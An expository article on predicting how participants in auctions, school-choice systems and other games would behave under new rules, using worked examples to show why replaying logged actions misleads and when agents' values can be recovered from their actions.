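# Predicting the effects of new rules in a multi-agent game from records of actions when payoffs are not observed

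## What is being predicted, and why is replaying the logged actions not enough?

Counterfactual prediction in a multi-agent game means forecasting what a group of decision-makers would do under new rules, and what would result. The evidence is usually a log of what they did under the existing rules. An advertising exchange might use years of bids from one auction format to predict what another format would earn. A school district might use families' ranked lists of schools to predict where children would end up if it changed which schools each family may choose from. Economists have worked on the problem since about 1950, mostly as structural estimation, and machine learning researchers have come to it through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour.

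The problem is hard because participants adapt. A participant's best action can change when the rules change, and again when the other participants adjust their actions. To work out the new best actions, an analyst needs to know what each participant wants and knows, which a log of actions does not record.

### The question stated formally

*Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) states the question in a form that covers most of the cases economists study. The old rules are a game G with N agents. Each agent i has a type θᵢ, its private characteristics, such as how much a bidder values the item on sale. Types come from a distribution F that the analyst does not know. Each agent picks an action aᵢ and receives a payoff uᵢ(a₁, …, a_N, θᵢ), which depends on everyone's actions and the agent's own type. The new rules are a second game G′, with its own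 available actions and payoff functions, played by agents whose types come from the same F. The analyst has a dataset D of actions from G and wants to predict what will happen in G′.

Predicting the effects of new rules requires choosing a quantity to compute, such as the seller's revenue, the agents' total welfare, how many firms enter a market, or the share of families who report their true preferences. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) states that any counterfactual exercise must specify both this quantity and how outcomes arise in the new environment. Most of the difficulty is in the second requirement, because it includes how the agents will behave.

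A strategy σᵢ is a rule that assigns an action to every type agent i might have. A set of strategies, one per agent, is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no agent of any type can raise its expected payoff by switching to another action while the others keep to their strategies:

E[uᵢ(σᵢ(θᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)] for every action a,

where the subscript −i stands for everyone except i, and the expectation runs over the others' types. Because of that expectation, equilibrium does not require every action to look good afterwards. A bidder who loses by a penny may wish it had bid more, and the bid can still have been the best one given what the bidder knew. Regret, in the sense used here, is the gap between the expected payoff of the best available action and that of the action the agent took. In equilibrium every agent's regret is zero. The usual defence of the assumption is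 that agents who play the same game many times against changing opponents learn to stop making costly mistakes.

### An auction worked through

Suppose two bidders compete for one item. Their values for the item are independent and uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and each bidder knows only its own value. Under the old rules, the seller runs a first-price auction, in which both submit sealed bids and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.

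A bidder gains nothing by winning at its full value, so it bids less. If the rival bids half its value, the rival's bids are uniform on [0, 1/2], and a bid of b, up to 1/2, wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v therefore expects a profit of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. It is thus an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their values. The higher of the two uniform values averages 2/3, and the seller collects half of it, so expected revenue is 1/3.

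Now the seller considers a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. The analyst has a very large log of first-price bids. The quickest forecast is replay, which applies the new payment formula to those bids. The lower of two uniform values averages 1/3, and each logged bid is half the bidder's value, so replay predicts average revenue of 1/6. Switching formats therefore appears to halve the seller's revenue.

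But bidders would not keep bidding half their values. In a second-price auction, a bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does. Bidding above its value can only add wins at a loss, and bidding below it can only give up profitable wins, so each bidder does best to bid its value whatever the other does. Expected revenue is then the expected lower value, 1/3, the same as in the first-price auction.

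If the seller sets a reserve price of 1/2, a floor below which the item will not be sold, replay fails completely. No logged bid exceeds 1/2, so under replay the item practically never sells and revenue is 0. In equilibrium, bidders whose values exceed 1/2 bid those values, and *Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2013) calculates the expected revenue from three cases. With probability 1/4, both values are below the reserve and the seller gets nothing. With probability 1/2, exactly one value exceeds the reserve and the winner pays 1/2. With probability 1/4, both values exceed the reserve and the winner pays the lower one, which averages 2/3 because the values are uniform over [1/2, 1]. Expected revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. The University of Edinburgh's *AGTA Tutorial 8 Solutions* (2026) reaches the same figure by integration.

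| New rules | Revenue by replay | Revenue in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Second price, no reserve | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Second price, reserve 1/4 | 5/24 | 3/8 |
| Second price, reserve 1/2 | 0 | 5/12 |

The direction of the error matters more than its size. Switching from the old auction, which earns 1/3, to a plain second-price auction leaves revenue unchanged, and adding a reserve of 1/2 raises it by 25%. A seller relying on the replay column would conclude that all of these changes reduce revenue. Hartline shows that no auction earns more from these two bidders than the one with a reserve of 1/2. A seller who had already chosen the second-price format and used replay only to set the reserve would pick 1/4. It would then earn 3/8 where it expected 5/24, and would have no reason to suspect that a different reserve would earn more.

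The replayed bids could not last, because bidders could earn more by changing them. Suppose both bidders kept bidding half their values under second-price rules without a reserve. A bidder with value 1/2 would bid 1/4, win half the time and pay 1/8 on average when it won, for an expected payoff of 3/16. If it bid its value instead, it would win every time at an average price of 1/4, for an expected payoff of 1/4. Its regret, the difference between these payoffs, is 1/16, a third of what it currently earns. With the reserve, a bidder with value 0.8 who keeps bidding 0.4 earns nothing, but it could win every time at a price of 1/2 by bidding its value, so its regret is 0.3.

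Replay is still used, partly because it takes little compute and scales to enormous logs. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (2025) describes a method for re-running a platform's logged advertising auctions under a different auction rule. The method assumes that the logged events contain everything relevant to the auctions. The paper presents this as an approximation, since what an advertiser would pay for a slot may depend on how many banners the same user has already seen. In the two-bidder example, the approximation fails for a more basic reason, which is that the bids themselves depend on the auction rule.

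Replay sometimes gives the right answer. If the log had come from a second-price auction without a reserve, replaying it with a reserve of 1/2 would have given exactly 5/12, because bidding one's value is optimal with or without the reserve. Replaying a log therefore means assuming that the rule change won't affect what agents do. This is reasonable for the first hours after a change, before anyone has noticed it, and for the few rule changes that don't alter anyone's best action.

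Replaying logged actions may not be enough even when those actions are honest. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2017) forecast the effects of a school choice reform in Boston, where the assignment procedure gives families no reason to misreport their preferences. The reform changed which schools a family could rank. A typical applicant for grade K1 gained three schools, lost sixteen and kept nine. A family's old list could not include schools it had not been allowed to rank, so Pathak and Shi had to estimate how families weigh schools in general and use those estimates to simulate the lists families would submit under the new rules.

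### Marschak and Lucas

The argument that behaviour shifts with policy is much older than online auctions. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) credits the clearest early statement of it to the economist Jacob Marschak, writing in 1953. If a government has tried a policy before, and an analyst can adjust for whatever else was different, the analyst can forecast the policy's effect from what happened last time. Marschak considered a commodity tax that nobody had ever levied. A proportional tax τ works through the price, so buyers pay P(1 + τ) when sellers receive P. An analyst who has estimated the demand and supply curves separately, from price movements before the tax, can add the tax and solve for the new price and quantity. Heckman stresses that the analyst must also be able to express the new policy as a variation of something that has varied before. The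 old data would not have helped if the government had introduced randomly fluctuating taxes into an economy that had never known such uncertainty.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas used this point to criticise the large forecasting models of the day in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, acknowledging Marschak in a footnote. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that the equations in such a model summarise people's decision rules, which are optimal for the circumstances people expect. Policy is one of those circumstances, so a change of policy changes the equations. One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to lapse next year hurries to buy now. With Lucas's figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, a credit that is typically off for five years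 and on for one stimulates investment about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied, and about seven times as much in the extreme case of a frequent but always short-lived credit. How much the critique matters in macroeconomic data is still in dispute. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch's 2005 finding that its importance for models of monetary policy was modest with Lindé's 2001 finding that the usual test cannot detect the problem in small samples.

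### Carrying over types instead of actions

Marschak's remedy was to estimate something that the policy does not change and use it to recompute behaviour under the new policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates this for machine learning, using the whole-economy models that central banks favour. A predictor trained on data from one policy regime cannot recover behaviour under another, however much of that data it has, but a model that separates preferences and technology from the policy rule can be solved again under a new rule. In a game, the analyst carries over the distribution of types, and the standard procedure has three steps.

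1. Infer the types. For each logged action, find the type for which that action was the best reply to the others' logged behaviour.
2. Solve the new game. Given the inferred distribution of types, compute the equilibrium strategies under the new rules.
3. Read off the outcome. Apply those strategies to the inferred types and average the revenue, the welfare or whatever else is in question.

In the auction log, bids are spread uniformly over [0, 1/2]. Against a rival who bids this way, a bid of b is optimal only for a bidder whose value is 2b, so the analyst doubles every bid and obtains values uniform on [0, 1]. In general, recovering values from bids takes a formula, which reduces to doubling in this case. Under second-price rules with a reserve of 1/2, every bidder whose value exceeds the reserve bids that value, so the analyst correctly predicts average revenue of 5/12 without having observed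 any values.

### What the three steps assume

Peysakhovich and colleagues list four assumptions behind the procedure. The first is that players are in equilibrium under both the old rules, where the actions were logged, and the new ones. The second is that only one distribution of types and one set of equilibrium strategies could produce the logged distribution of actions. The third is that the new game has only one equilibrium, and the fourth is that the analyst has specified the payoffs correctly.

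The requirement that only one distribution of types fit the data is called identification. A longer log reduces sampling error, but identification concerns what would remain unknown even if the log were infinite. Heckman defines it using a set of candidate models, each of which implies both something observable and an answer to the analyst's question. The answer is identified if any two models that agree on what is observable also agree on the answer. Otherwise, the data and assumptions leave an identified set, which contains all the answers that fit equally well.

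Peysakhovich and colleagues give an example that needs only a small change to the running auction. Suppose the log comes from a second-price auction that already has a reserve of 1/2. Bidders with values above 1/2 bid their values, so the analyst can read those values from the log. A bidder with a value below 1/2 cannot profitably win and earns zero from any bid under the reserve, so all such bids are equally good. The log therefore shows that half the bidders have values below 1/2, but not how far below. Now suppose the seller asks what it would earn with no reserve. The answer is 1/6 if the low values are all zero, and 13/24 if they are all just under 1/2. The truth, with uniform values, is 1/3, but logging more auctions under the same reserve would not narrow the range. Estimation software may still report a single number. In the simulation by Peysakhovich and colleagues, maximum-likelihood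 estimation returned one of the equally likely types at random. The same log is enough, however, if the seller asks about raising the reserve to 0.6, because only values above 0.6 affect the result. Peysakhovich and colleagues assume that the whole distribution of types can be recovered, which is more than some questions require. Marschak had already observed that different policy questions call for different parts of the model.

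An analyst can always get a single prediction by assuming more, for instance that low values follow the same uniform pattern as high ones. Heckman warns that when such assumptions are just strong enough to produce a unique answer, no data can test them. Another analyst could assume a different pattern, fit the log equally well and predict a different revenue.

The new game may have more than one equilibrium, even if it is a plain second-price auction. Suppose two bidders each value the item at no more than 1, and one always bids 1 while the other always bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying at least 1, so neither gains by changing its bid, and revenue is zero. Analysts usually dismiss this equilibrium because bidding one's value is never worse than either of these strategies and is sometimes better. That is sensible, but it adds an assumption about which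 equilibrium the bidders will play, and many games offer no such way to choose.

The assumptions about equilibrium and about payoffs tend to fail together, and their failures can't be told apart from the log. Suppose the bidders dislike risk, so that each acts to maximise the square root of its gain in money. In the first-price auction they then bid two-thirds of their values, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning, and revenue is 4/9. An analyst who believes that they care only about average profit doubles the bids, as before, infers values of up to 4/3, and predicts that a second-price auction would also earn 4/9. It would earn 1/3, because bidding one's value remains optimal there even for bidders who dislike risk. The seller would therefore lose a quarter of its revenue on a change that the analyst predicted would have no effect. Bidders who cared only about profit but habitually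 bid too high could have produced the same log and led the analyst into the same mistake. Standard errors do not reflect this mistake, because they are calculated as if the model were correct and measure only the effect of a finite sample. Peysakhovich and colleagues are concerned instead with the error from a model that is "precisely incorrect but approximately true".

The assumption that bidders reach equilibrium after the rules change is separate from the assumption that they were in equilibrium before. If bidders were slow to notice the new format and kept bidding half their values, the replay figure of 1/6 would be correct until they adjusted. The three-step procedure assumes that bidders adapt completely and replay assumes that they don't adapt at all, but a real market may spend a long time in between.

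The formal question also assumes that the types in G′ come from the same distribution F as those in G. New rules may attract different participants, or change what the existing ones want. Pathak and Shi raise the second possibility for Boston, because the district changed both which schools families could choose and how it presented those schools, and the presentation alone might have changed families' preferences. The economist John Rust goes further in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* and doubts whether any parameter is truly invariant to policy. This is less of a concern for a bidder who wants an item for resale at a known price than for a parent forming an opinion of a school from a web page. An analyst has to judge it case by case, since a log made entirely under the old rules cannot show how types respond to new ones.

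## When can bids or rankings be turned back into what agents want?

Agents' types are easiest to infer from their actions when the types are the only thing the analyst doesn't know. The rules of an auction fix who wins and what the winner pays, so a bidder's profit is its value minus a known payment. A school district's assignment procedure similarly fixes how families' ranked lists become places. In both settings, the analyst can write down the problem that an agent's action solves, except for the agent's type, and tries to infer the type from the action. Hortaçsu and Perrigne (2021), in *Empirical Perspectives on Auctions*, attribute the fast growth of research on auction data partly to well-defined rules and partly to the fact that public agencies often have to publish the bids they receive.

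### Recovering values from first-price bids

Take a sealed-bid first-price auction with n bidders whose values are independent draws from one distribution. Let G(b) be the probability that a given rival bids less than b, and g(b) the corresponding density. A bid of b beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so a bidder with value v expects a profit of

(v − b) G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

A slightly higher bid wins more often but costs more whenever it wins. At the best bid these two effects cancel, which means that the derivative with respect to b is zero:

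(v − b)(n − 1) g(b) G(b)ⁿ⁻² = G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Solving for v gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) g(b)).

Every term on the right side of the formula can be computed from the log. In the running example, there are two bidders and bids are uniform on [0, 1/2], so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2. The formula gives v = b + 2b/2 = 2b, the doubling rule from before. With three bidders and the same uniform values, each bids two-thirds of its value, and the formula gives v = 3b/2.

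Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, turned this into an estimation method. The analyst estimates G and g from the logged bids, uses the formula to attach a value to each bid, and then estimates the distribution of those values without assuming its shape. Earlier researchers had solved for equilibrium bids as a function of the value distribution. Because that distribution was unknown, they had to assume a convenient form for it or resort to simulation. Athey and Haile (2006), in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, explain why the new approach avoids this difficulty. Each bidder responds to the distribution of its rivals' bids, and if the bidders are in equilibrium, the analyst can observe that distribution without solving the game.

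If the log contains every bid, the analyst can recover values that are not independent by replacing G(b)ⁿ⁻¹ with the distribution of the highest rival bid in auctions where the bidder bid b. If the values are independent, the winning bids alone are enough. All n bids fall below b with probability G(b)ⁿ, so the analyst can recover G by taking the nth root of the distribution of winning bids.

In either case the analyst has to know n, the number of bidders. If the analyst thought the two-bidder auctions in the running example had three bidders, the formula would give 3b/2 instead of 2b, and every inferred value would be a quarter too low. This mistake is easy to make because a log may omit bidders who considered an auction and stayed out. *Estimating First-Price Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders* notes that Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong could recover the number of bidders when it was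 the same in every auction, and proposes a method for logs in which it is missing or wrong. *Nonparametric Identification of First-Price Auction with Unobserved Competition* (2019) treats the number as a hidden quantity that varies between auctions, and uses the fact that the distribution of equilibrium bids stops abruptly at its upper end.

### One log, three explanations

The formula also depends on assumptions about what bidders care about and what they know. Each row of the table below describes a different pair of bidders. All three pairs would produce the same first-price log, with bids spread evenly over [0, 1/2] and average revenue of 1/3, but they would respond differently to new rules.

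| Bidders behind the log | Revenue, second price, no reserve | Revenue, second price, reserve 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Private values up to 1, care only about average profit | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Private values up to 3/4, dislike risk | 0.250 | 0.287 |
| One value common to both, each bidder has a partial estimate | 0.333 | 0.309 |

An analyst who uses the formula predicts the first row and recommends the reserve. If either of the other rows is true, the seller earns less with the reserve than in the old auction.

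The second row comes from the bidders' attitude to risk. If a bidder maximises the expectation of some function U of its gain in money, the same derivation gives

U(v − b) / U′(v − b) = G(b) / ((n − 1) g(b)).

When U is the square root, the left side is 2(v − b). The gap between value and bid is therefore half what the standard formula implies, and v = 3b/2 instead of 2b. Other degrees of risk aversion fit the log equally well, each with its own range of values, so the analyst has to restrict U before estimating anything. *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, by Campo, Guerre and colleagues, gives U a form with a few unknown parameters, estimates those parameters along with the values, and tests for risk neutrality in timber sales by the US Forest Service. This approach is less precise, because its parameter estimates improve more slowly as the log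 grows than parameter estimates ordinarily do.

In the third row the item is worth the same to both bidders, as an oil tract might be, but neither knows how much. Each has an estimate drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the true worth is the average of the two estimates. Winning implies that the rival's estimate was lower, so the item is worth less than the winner's own estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, and a careful bidder allows for it in advance. In this example, doing so leads each to bid half its estimate, so the log looks just like the one from bidders with private values. But a reserve price of 1/2 would affect the two kinds of bidders differently. With private values, everyone who values the item above 1/2 would take part. Here, anyone with an estimate below 2/3 would stay out, because a bidder with an estimate of exactly 2/3 who wins unopposed can infer that the rival's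 estimate was below 2/3. Such an estimate averages 1/3, which makes the item worth 1/2 on average.

Laffont and Vuong argued in 1996 that this ambiguity is general. Athey and Haile give a short proof that for any common-value model, some private-value model generates the same bids. When values are common, the formula instead returns what the item would be worth to a bidder if the strongest rival's information were exactly as favourable as its own. That quantity depends on the number of rivals and is not enough to simulate a different auction.

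Varying the number of bidders can test whether values are private or common. Haile, Hong and Shum applied the inversion separately to timber auctions with different numbers of bidders. As that number grows, the inferred distribution of values should stay the same if values are private, but shift down if they are common, because more competition makes the winner's curse worse. Their preliminary results suggested that common values matter little for some kinds of timber contract. The test would mislead if more bidders entered auctions because the tracts were attractive, so they used differences in competition that came from the number of nearby sawmills and logging firms.

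For offshore oil, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter had records of both the bids and what each tract eventually produced. In Athey and Haile's account of their results, a firm that bid $1 million should have lowered its estimate of a tract's worth on learning that it had won, by about $2 million if there were few potential bidders and by about $5 million if there were more. The production records also allowed a rare check on the equilibrium assumption. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter compared the expected worth implied by the bids with the tracts' actual worth, and could not reject that the two were equal. This is encouraging, but such a test can miss moderate departures from equilibrium, and very few logs record what the item was really worth.

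### Hidden features, hidden bidders and cartels

Bidders often see something about the item that isn't in the log. Suppose that half the items in a two-bidder auction are worth an extra 1 to both bidders, that both can see which items these are, and that the rest of each bidder's value is uniform on [0, 1] as before. A bidder who values such an item at 1.5 bids 1.25, knowing that the rival will bid less half the time. But an analyst who pools all the auctions finds that three-quarters of bids are below 1.25. The bidder then appears to have had a good chance of winning with a lower bid, so the formula gives a value of 2 rather than the true 1.5.

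In this exaggerated case, anyone plotting the bids would notice two separate clusters. In real auctions the clusters overlap, and the usual sign of a hidden difference between items is that bids within an auction are correlated. Krasnokutskaya's method, as described by Athey and Haile, treats the bids in one auction as noisy measurements of the same hidden feature, and uses statistical methods developed for measurement error to separate that feature from what is particular to each bidder. This works if the feature adds the same amount to every bidder's value and is unrelated to their individual tastes. Others have used the number of bidders as a proxy for the hidden feature, which requires that better items always attract more bidders.

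When an auction has a reserve price, bidders with values below it are missing from the records. As the earlier second-price auction example showed, this can make it impossible to predict revenue without a reserve. *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions* (Haile and Tamer, 2003) shows that choosing a better reserve requires less information. Let F be the distribution of values and c what the item is worth to the seller. The best reserve is the price p that maximises (p − c)(1 − F(p)), which is also the profit-maximising price for a monopolist. Dropping every bidder below the current reserve multiplies 1 − F(p) by the same constant at all higher prices, so the best price stays the same if it is above the current reserve. If the current reserve is already too high, the calculation returns the current reserve, and the seller learns that it may be too high but not what to replace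 it with. Both results require that profit have a single peak.

The formula also assumes that bidders compete. Cartel members bid further below their values than competitors do, so an analyst who treats them as competitors will infer values that are too low.

### Bounds from ascending auctions

In an ascending (English) auction, bidders can respond to one another as the price rises. In the textbook version, each bidder holds down a button until the price reaches that bidder's limit. With private values, the limit is the bidder's value, so the final price equals the second-highest value. Athey and Haile point out that if values are independent, the final prices and the number of bidders determine the distribution of values. This fails if values are correlated, because the auction stops before the winner reaches its limit, and an analyst could raise the winners' values in the model without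 changing the log.

Few real auctions make bidders hold down a button until they drop out. Bidders call out prices when they like, some jump well above the standing bid, and some say nothing because others have already taken the price past their limit. In the Forest Service auctions that Haile and Tamer studied, the top two bids typically differed by 10 to 20 times the minimum increment. A losing bidder's last bid may therefore be far below the bidder's value. Haile and Tamer left these details unmodeled and assumed only that bidders do not bid more than their values and do not let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat.

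These two assumptions are enough to bound the distribution of values. Suppose that in a log of two-bidder auctions with a negligible increment, the losing bid was below 0.5 in 80% of auctions and the winning bid in 70%. Since bidders never bid above their values, the lower of the two values can be below 0.5 in at most 80% of auctions. Since the loser would have beaten any price below its value, the lower value cannot exceed the winning bid, so it must be below 0.5 in at least 70%. If a share F of all bidders have values below 0.5, the lower of two independent values is below 0.5 with probability 1 − (1 − F)². This probability is between 0.7 and 0.8, so F is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

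Repeating the calculation at every price gives an upper and a lower curve for the distribution of values. With more than two bidders, there are several such inequalities at each price, and the analyst keeps the tightest. If the bidders behave as in the button auction, the two curves coincide, so the weaker assumptions determine the distribution as precisely as the button model does. With an unlimited log, the curves can cross only if some assumption is wrong, but in a small log, estimation error alone can make them cross. In Haile and Tamer's simulations with jump bidding, estimates based on the button model were often badly off. Such estimates can lie outside the bounds however long the log is.

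These two curves don't directly give the best reserve price, because it depends on the slope of the distribution and the curves limit only its height. Haile and Tamer therefore use the curves to calculate the lowest and highest possible profit at each reserve price. The best reserve must earn at least the peak of the lowest-profit curve, so it can't be a price whose highest possible profit is below that peak.

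They applied this to timber sold in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990, when the average reserve price was about $54 per thousand board feet. If the standing timber was worth $20 to the government, the best reserve was between $62 and $110, and moving to the middle of that range could have lowered profit by as much as $2.74 or raised it by as much as $6.67. If the standing timber was worth $80, the best reserve was between $98 and $126, and moving to the middle of that range would have raised profit by between $6.82 and $15.03. The Forest Service's reserves were therefore almost certainly below the profit-maximising level, but the case for raising them depended mostly on what the standing timber was worth to the government, which could not be inferred from bids. The agency also had a policy of selling at least 85% of the timber it offered, so profit was not its only aim.

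In later work, Chesher and Rosen (2017), in *Incomplete English Auction Models with Heterogeneity*, keep the two assumptions about behaviour but drop the requirement that values be private and independent. Kim, Kim and Pal (2026), in *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*, study markets where similar items are sold one after another. The assumption that nobody passes up a profitable win can fail there. A used-car dealer, for example, may let a rival win a car at a price the dealer could profitably beat, because a similar car is next in line.

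Kim and colleagues assume instead that a losing bidder expects at least as much from waiting as it would have gained by winning. Suppose the current car sells for 100 and the next one is worth 10% less to every bidder. A loser who values the current car at v gave up a profit of v − 100, and waiting can be worth at most 0.9v, so v is at most 1,000. The original assumption would limit v to 100. If the next car cannot sell for less than 80, waiting is worth at most 0.9v − 80, and the limit falls to 200. These bounds can be wide, but in simulations of such markets the original lower bound exceeded the upper bound. For wholesale used cars in Korea, Kim and colleagues estimate that the option to wait lowers revenue in the first auction by 8–11%.

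### Advertising slots

Search engines have sold advertising slots through a generalised second-price auction. Advertisers bid an amount per click, higher bids get more prominent slots, and each advertiser pays roughly the next bid below its own. Unlike in an ordinary second-price auction, bidding one's value is not always best, because a lower slot may bring slightly fewer clicks at a much lower price. In 2007 Varian, and separately Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, analysed equilibria in which no advertiser would prefer another's slot at the price the other pays.

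If advertisers are content with their slots, we can put limits on how much each one values a click. Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day at $1.00 each. The slot above brings 150 clicks at $1.40, so moving up would bring 50 more clicks for another $110, or $2.20 per extra click. The slot below brings 60 clicks at $0.70, so moving down would lose 40 clicks and save $58, or $1.45 per lost click. An advertiser who is content to stay must therefore value a click at between $1.45 and $2.20.

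Athey and Nekipelov later narrowed such ranges to single values by using the fact that one bid stays in force for many searches while the competing advertisers and the search engine's quality scores keep changing. A slightly higher bid therefore buys slightly more clicks on average, at a slightly higher total cost. At the best bid, the cost of the last click equals its value to the advertiser. This is the same kind of first-order condition as in the first-price auction, and it likewise assumes that bidders choose their bids well.

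### Ranked lists of schools

Families usually pay no price for school places, so preferences must be measured in another unit. *Revealed Preference Analysis of School Choice Models* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2019) uses distance. A school's value to a student is the student's taste for the school minus the distance to it, and the analyst measures a preference for one school over another by the extra distance a family would accept.

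How much a student's ranked list of schools reveals about their preferences depends on the assignment procedure. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to their first choice, and each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace students with lower priority, and no place is final until the process ends. Being rejected by one school doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next, so no student can gain by misreporting. If a student lists school A above school B, the analyst can conclude that the student prefers A. A long list yields many such comparisons, whereas a purchase only shows which product the buyer liked best.

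Even here, a submitted ranking may not match what a student wants. Many districts limit the length of the list, and a student with few slots may sensibly leave out a school they have little chance of getting into. Some applicants also make mistakes. Agarwal and Somaini cite a study by Hassidim and others in which applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. Just under 20% omitted the scholarship version or ranked it below the version without one. Hardly any of these errors changed where the applicant ended up, since most came from applicants with little chance of a scholarship.

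For this reason some analysts ignore the lists and use the final assignments. If every student ends up at their favorite school among those whose admission cutoffs they meet, then a student who qualified for A and B and attends B must prefer B. Fack and co-authors took this approach to high schools in Paris. Mistakes in the lists don't affect it if they leave the assignments unchanged, but the assignments don't show how a student ranks schools whose cutoffs they missed. The analyst has to infer that from students with higher scores, assuming that their tastes are otherwise similar.

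Other districts use immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, in which every round's admissions are final. A popular school may fill up in the first round, so listing it second is often useless. Families then have a reason to be strategic, and their lists are best understood as choices among lotteries. Each possible list R gives a student a set of admission chances L_R, one for each school. A student with values v for the schools submits R only if

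v · L_R ≥ v · L_R′ for every other list R′,

where v · L_R is the sum of each school's value times the chance of getting in.

Suppose a family is interested in schools A and B, both of which fill up in the first round, and will otherwise get a default school whose value is set at zero. Listing A first gives a 30% chance of A, and listing B first gives an 80% chance of B. The family lists A first only if 0.3 times the value of A is at least 0.8 times the value of B, so A must be worth at least 2.67 times as much as B. A list with A on top therefore reveals a strong preference for A, which is more than the same list would reveal under deferred acceptance. A list with B on top shows only that A is worth at most 2.67 times as much as B, so the family may still prefer A. An analyst who took these lists as truthful would underestimate the demand for A.

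To estimate admission chances, Agarwal and Somaini repeatedly draw artificial groups of applicants from the log, run the assignment on each group, and record the cutoff at which each school fills. Like the auction formula, this method uses the other participants' observed behaviour instead of solving the game. Distance then helps to show how tastes are distributed. Families who live further from A must like it more to list it first, so the distribution can be inferred from how quickly such lists become rarer with distance. This argument fails if families who particularly like a school tend to move near it.

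The harder problem is that families act on the chances they believe they have. If a family thinks its chance at A is 5%, it will list B first unless A is worth 16 times as much. An analyst using the true chance of 30% would wrongly conclude that A is worth less than 2.67 times as much as B. The analyst cannot detect this error from the lists, because any list is optimal for some set of values as long as each school on it is within reach. Kapor and co-authors surveyed families in New Haven and found large errors in families' beliefs about their chances. Such errors can distort predictions about reform. Agarwal and Somaini report that most studies find slightly higher average welfare under immediate acceptance than under deferred acceptance if families behave as in equilibrium, and that analysts can overstate even this small advantage when families' beliefs are mistaken.

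Separate papers by He and Hwang depend less on beliefs by assuming only that families know which schools are harder to get into. Suppose school A is harder to get into than school B. A family that lists A above B must then prefer A, because otherwise it could swap them and have a better chance at the school it likes more. A family that lists B above A might prefer either. If 40% of families interested in both schools list A above B, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

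## Why do choices among a few actions leave payoffs undetermined?

In many games, the analyst has to infer what every combination of actions is worth to each agent, but a record of choices among a few actions provides only a few frequencies to infer this from. The rules don't specify these payoffs when, for example, a firm decides whether to enter a market or a driver picks one of three routes. In an auction, by contrast, the rules determine most of a bidder's payoff, and the analyst only has to infer how much the bidder values the item.

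### A vendor and an inspector

Suppose that each day a street vendor without a permit sells at either the market or the station, and an inspector visits one of the two. Neither knows in advance where the other will go. In the log, each chooses the market half the time and the station half the time, with no pattern the other could exploit. The city now plans to install a camera at the market and use it to fine the vendor t for every day spent there, whether or not the inspector comes.

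An agent who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, since otherwise it would take the better one every time. Let q be the probability that the inspector is at the station. Let D₁ be what the vendor gains by choosing the market over the station when the inspector is at the station, and D₂ the same gain when the inspector is at the market. The vendor is indifferent if

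qD₁ + (1 − q)D₂ = 0.

With q = 1/2, this gives D₁ = −D₂ = k, where k measures how much the vendor gains by avoiding the inspector. The log is equally consistent with every value of k.

The fine lowers both gains by t, so the new equilibrium requires q(k − t) + (1 − q)(−k − t) = 0, which gives

q = 1/2 + t/(2k).

| k | q after a fine of 0.5 | q after all the vendor's payoffs double |
|---|---|---|
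| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The inspector has to spend more time at the station, because otherwise the market would not be worth the fine to the vendor. If avoiding the inspector matters a great deal to the vendor, a small shift toward the station is enough. If k is below 0.5, the vendor abandons the market and the inspector always goes to the station. The analyst cannot tell from the log which row applies.

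An analyst can't determine even the direction of the change from the log. A k of −1 also fits, and would mean the vendor likes having the inspector nearby, perhaps because the inspector keeps thieves away. In the corresponding equilibrium, q falls to 0.25. The analyst can reasonably rule this out, but only by using knowledge about vendors from outside the log.

The last column differs from the others because its prediction doesn't depend on k. If a rule change doubled everything the vendor stood to gain or lose, k would become 2k and q would stay at 1/2. We can therefore identify this prediction without identifying the payoffs. The effect of the fine is harder to predict because the fine is in money, and the log contains no choice in which the vendor gave up money to avoid an inspection. Auctions don't have this problem if bidders care only about average profit, because every bid is an amount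 of money.

### Counting equations and unknowns

The vendor has four payoffs, one for each combination of the vendor's and the inspector's locations. Adding the same amount to both payoffs for a given inspector location would not change any choice, so behaviour under the old rules depends only on the two differences D₁ and D₂. One equation links these differences, which leaves one unknown.

Larger games leave more payoffs undetermined. If an agent has m actions and its rivals have n possible combinations of actions, its table has m × n payoffs, but indifference among all m actions gives only m − 1 equations. With five firms that each choose among three price levels, each firm's table has 3 × 81 = 243 payoffs and the log gives only two equations. An action that the agent never takes gives only an inequality, because the analyst learns only that it pays no more than the actions the agent does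 take. A table of zeros satisfies all these conditions, since an agent whose payoffs are all equal is indifferent among its actions.

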